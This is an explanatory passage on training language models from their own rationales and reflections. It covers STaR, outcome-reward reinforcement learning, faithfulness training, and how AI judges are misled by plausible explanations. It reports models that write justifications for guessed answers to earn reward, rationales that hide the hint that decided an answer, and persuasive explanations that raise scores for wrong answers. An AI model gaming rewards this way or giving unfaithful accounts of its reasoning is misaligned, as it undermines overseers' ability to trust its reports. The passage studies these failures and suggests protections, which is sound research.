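3. If the answer is wrong, the loop shows the model the right answer as a hint and has it write another rationale. The loop keeps this one if it ends in the right answer.
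4. The loop deletes the hints and fine-tunes the original model on everything it kept. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write such text.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round.

Without step 3, the model would never train on the questions it fails. Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The table gives its accuracy on everyday multiple-choice questions and on school mathematics.

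| Version of GPT-J | CommonSenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples with rationales, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonSenseQA, this nearly matched a model 30 times larger that had trained on answers alone (73.0%).

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Comparing a rationale with an answer key tests only its final answer. In one STaR question, Billy bought coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the model had to answer where he might have been. It wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." This rationale passes because the answer in the key is train station.

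How often this happens depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly through sound reasoning and guesses on the other 60. With five options per question, 12 guesses will be right, so 12 of the 52 rationales that pass (23%) come from lucky guesses. With two options, the figure is 30 of 70 (43%). Zelikman and colleagues name yes-or-no questions as a weakness of their method for this reason. They also tried sampling more varied rationales instead of giving hints. This produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and models trained on those rationales did worse.

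The hints create another problem, because a rationale can leave out the hint that decided the answer. Planted-hint tests check for this omission, and it occurs in the Billy example. The model there came from a version of STaR that had seen some hints in training, and it had apparently learned that the hinted answer is always right. STaR then deletes the hint and trains on the rationale as if the model had reached the answer unaided. The trained model gets no hint, so it may still use the steps it learns this way. But reasoning towards a known answer can produce steps that exist only to reach it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes models that had to explain how a student might arrive at a particular wrong answer. One correctly worked out 18, then changed the calculation for no reason to get the required 36.

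Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, now a standard way to train reasoning models, also rewards only the final answer. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) points out that a model can earn full reward by guessing the answer and then writing a justification. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects small models' reasoning on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut each reasoning trace off at every point and compared the probability of the model's final answer there with its probability after the full trace. The average difference shows how much the answer depends on the trace.

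In a 3-billion-parameter model, this dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 tasks it ended close to zero, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. On tasks where traces ended up both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reasoning improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues could fix much of this. Fine-tuning on a few good traces beforehand helped, and so did adding their measures to the reward, which did not lower accuracy.

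### When training on rationales lowers accuracy

Training a model on rationales can make it worse, even when those rationales led to right answers. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 tasks and kept only those that ended in the right answer. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 examples per task, once with the rationales and once with the answers alone.

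Training on rationales raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four sets of mathematics problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the rationales had caused the drop. They read 100 cases where only the model trained on rationales was wrong, and found faulty or off-topic reasoning in 75 and a restatement of the question in 23. In one case, the task was to classify a news item about a computer company postponing its user conference. The model reasoned that the item was about a company's decisions and answered "Business", while the model trained on answers alone, which had no such reasoning to follow, correctly answered "Science/Technology".

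The study also reports better calibration, which it calls "reliability". A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Zhu and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. Fine-tuning usually makes calibration worse, and training with rationales reduced this harm on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.51 after training on answers alone and 0.06 after training with rationales. This is probably because ten separate rationales tend to reach different answers when the model is uncertain, while a model that answers immediately repeats the same guess. Better calibration helps a user decide when to trust an answer, but it doesn't make the rationale faithful or correct.

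### Rewarding a reflection for later success

A loop can score a reflection by whether the next attempt succeeds. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails a task writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, training makes the words of the reflection more likely, but not those of the answer. This is meant to make the model better at reflecting in general rather than at that one task. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes a variant that also rewards the successful attempt and trains the model to repeat it without the reflection in its prompt.

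Some of this reward goes to useless reflections. If 30% of second attempts would succeed anyway, 30% of reflections that make no difference still earn the reward. These chance rewards are no more likely for one kind of useless reflection than another, so they should mostly slow training down.

Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, wanted reflections that help with new tasks as well as with the one that failed. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The actor attempts three or five tasks under a set of standing instructions. The reflector reads the full records, writes an analysis and then writes new instructions. Only the reflector's weights change, and its reward is

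```
the actor's average score when it attempts the same tasks again
under the new instructions
```

For each set of records, the reflector writes eight versions of the instructions, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, the text game used to test Reflexion, and errands on a small grid in the game MiniHack. Shalev and colleagues trained separate reflectors for each game on four types of task and tested them on other types. In each test, a reflector revised the instructions ten times, seeing new tasks each time. The table gives the actor's success rate with the best of the ten versions, averaged over ten runs.

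| Type of task | Original instructions | Three records: untrained, trained | Five records: untrained, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it away | 13.3% | 42.4%, 49.2% | 38.8%, 48.0% |
| Put away two objects | 27.7% | 34.6%, 42.5% | 28.3%, 41.2% |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0% | 48.4%, 51.9% | 42.8%, 48.1% |
| Read an item | 29.1% | 34.7%, 38.4% | 32.2%, 40.0% |
| Put on an item | 24.8% | 26.6%, 30.0% | 22.8%, 34.1% |
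| Zap a wand | 10.4% | 18.8%, 14.1% | 23.1%, 27.8% |

The trained reflector did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.4 points with three records and 8.5 with five. The runs varied enough that chance could explain some of the individual gaps, but it could not easily explain the overall pattern. The improvement over the original instructions is less certain, because Shalev and colleagues chose the best version using the same tasks that produced its reported score. This inflates the scores of both reflectors but not the score of the original instructions.

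Transfer between the games was mixed. The MiniHack reflector trained on five records beat the untrained model on four of the six types of household task, scoring 40.6% against 21.9% on heating an object, for example. The one trained on three records did worse than the untrained model on all six.

This reward selects for instructions that make this actor succeed. The actor never sees the analysis, so the analysis affects the reward only through the instructions. In one example, the actor had failed to put away a cooled potato. The reflector wrote that the actor hadn't found "a cool potato or a plate", and advised it to look in places such as the fridge. In ALFWorld, the actor has to take an ordinary potato to the fridge and cool it, so the diagnosis is at best half right, but the advice sends the actor to the appliance it needs. A false instruction can also earn reward if it helps the actor.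 In Melcer and colleagues' search, the false instruction that every puzzle has an answer would have earned reward this way.

The reward also doesn't directly measure whether a lesson helps on other tasks. A lesson such as "the mug is on desk 1" would help when the actor repeats the same task but be useless in another house. Shalev and colleagues told the reflector to write for future tasks, and the gains on new types of task suggest that it learned some general lessons.

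### Rewarding a faithful explanation

Training for faithfulness needs examples of faithful explanations, and nobody can write these in advance, because they depend on how the particular model behaves. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate ones by experiment. They hid each word of a text in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell:

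```
influence of a word = probability of the answer with the full text
                      - probability of the answer with the word hidden
```

Researchers fine-tuned two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 explanations for each task. If a model calls "I hate waking up early" negative, and hiding "hate" lowers the probability of that answer most, the target explanation is "hate". An explanation counted as faithful if hiding the word the model named changed the model's answer. In two other styles of explanation, the model had to rewrite the text itself, either by hiding the word or by replacing it so that the answer would change.

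Faithfulness improved in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. When the 13B model classified tweets as positive or negative, the share of its one-word explanations that were faithful rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. For many tweets no single word decides the answer, so even the target explanations passed the same test only 30.4% of the time, close to the most that any one-word explanation could achieve. Training on the correct answers instead of the explanations left the share almost unchanged, at 14.1%.

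The ability carried over only partly to new tasks. After training on tweets, the 13B model's one-word explanations became 7.2 percentage points more faithful when it compared pairs of sentences and 4.4 points more faithful when it sorted news by topic. The two styles that rewrite the text didn't transfer reliably, although training in one style often helped with the others on the same task. Doi and colleagues didn't test explanations built from another model's answers, so the models may partly have learned which words usually matter to any reader. The method also covers only simple classification and would be hard to extend to paragraph-long explanations.

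Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning on explanations in free text. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that the motive is to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, the model says that Jordan wants to take credit. The added word changed the answer, so a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. The reward is

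```
1  if the explanation mentions the addition and the addition changed the answer
1  if it doesn't mention the addition and the answer stayed the same
0  otherwise
```

The additions were either stray words like "secretly" or hints such as a teacher's opinion. In half of the training examples, the addition changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half the reward.

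For stray words, the correlation between mentioning an addition and being influenced by it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. If the models mentioned the addition about half the time, they were right in about 77% and 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. For hints, Cheah and colleagues report correlations of 0.664 and 0.607. But they give the same two numbers for a different experiment, in which fine-tuned models only said yes or no when asked whether the hint had changed their answer, so at least one pair is probably a copying error.

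In the yes-or-no experiment, models that had learned to detect an influence often failed to mention it when they explained their answers. They seem to need training in disclosing influences as well as detecting them.

The trained models kept their advantage on new sets of questions, but learning to report one kind of influence barely helped with the other. After training on stray words, Llama's correlation for hints was only 0.18, and training on hints had no similar effect for stray words in either model. The training signal is also flawed, because Cheah and colleagues recorded which additions changed the answer before training and never updated the record, although the model's decisions could shift as it trained. Some of the gain may therefore come from decisions drifting towards the old record rather than from better explanations.

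The explanations also became shorter, especially when the model judged that the addition had no effect. The reward depends only on one word or phrase, so a model has no incentive to explain the rest of its decision. A program detected mentions by looking for forms of the added word, so it could presumably count "the word 'secretly' made no difference" as a disclosure.

### Why the two rewards favour different text

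Suppose the model copied the thresholds in its second packing rule from a published program. The explanation "I copied these thresholds" would be faithful, but it wouldn't suggest a change for the next round. "Small items are rare, so raise the upper threshold to 24" would probably improve the score, even though it doesn't explain where the original 20 came from. Training on later success would favour this second explanation, whereas training on faithfulness would favour the first.

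Usefulness and faithfulness can coincide when the model's own reasons affect what the loop should try next, so a reward for later success might also favour an accurate report that the 20 was a guess. None of these experiments tested this. Shalev and colleagues didn't check whether their reflections were faithful, and neither study of faithfulness training checked whether the explanations helped a later attempt.

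Training meant to improve the candidates in a search loop should therefore reward explanations that lead to later success. Training for faithfulness makes more sense when people want to know what influenced a decision, such as whether a loan was refused because of the applicant's religion.

### Evaluators that read the rationale

Both kinds of training depend on a test that a rationale can't pass just by being well written. Many search loops instead use a model as the evaluator and give it the rationale along with the candidate. A convincing rationale can then raise a bad candidate's score, and each round of selection will favour plausible text, whether or not the candidates are improving.

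Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured the effect on 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. Each model judged the same answers with and without an explanation, and had no answer key. The table gives the average share of answers the judges rejected.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
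|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain justifications misled the judges as much as arguments designed to persuade. When judges had called an answer "definitely incorrect", they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once it came with a plausible explanation. Empty text in the form of an explanation reversed only 10% of these verdicts, and explanations taken from other questions made judges reject more answers. The judges were therefore responding to support for the particular answer rather than to the extra text.

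Explanations made judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well the judges told the two apart. This might do little harm to a search's ranking if every candidate had an equally good explanation, but candidates differ in their rationales as well as their quality. In this experiment, judges accepted 70% of wrong answers that had a plain justification and 77% of right answers that had none, so the justification made up for most of the disadvantage of being wrong. A loop that trains on such verdicts can raise its scores by improving only the explanations.

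When judges read explanations, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points for open models but rose slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, made them less easily misled on average, but the benefit varied widely between models. The simplest protection is to withhold the rationale from the evaluator. For programs, this also means removing the comments, because the evaluator would read them along with the code.

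When a model has to score the rationale itself, the wording of the question matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested models that judged explanations of why a request had been denied. An explanation was good if changing the facts it named would get the request approved, which the researchers could check exactly. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of explanations, and they rated a good explanation above a bad one only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna rated the good explanation higher 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%. Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time, and the researchers needed the exact check to find out which judges they could trust.
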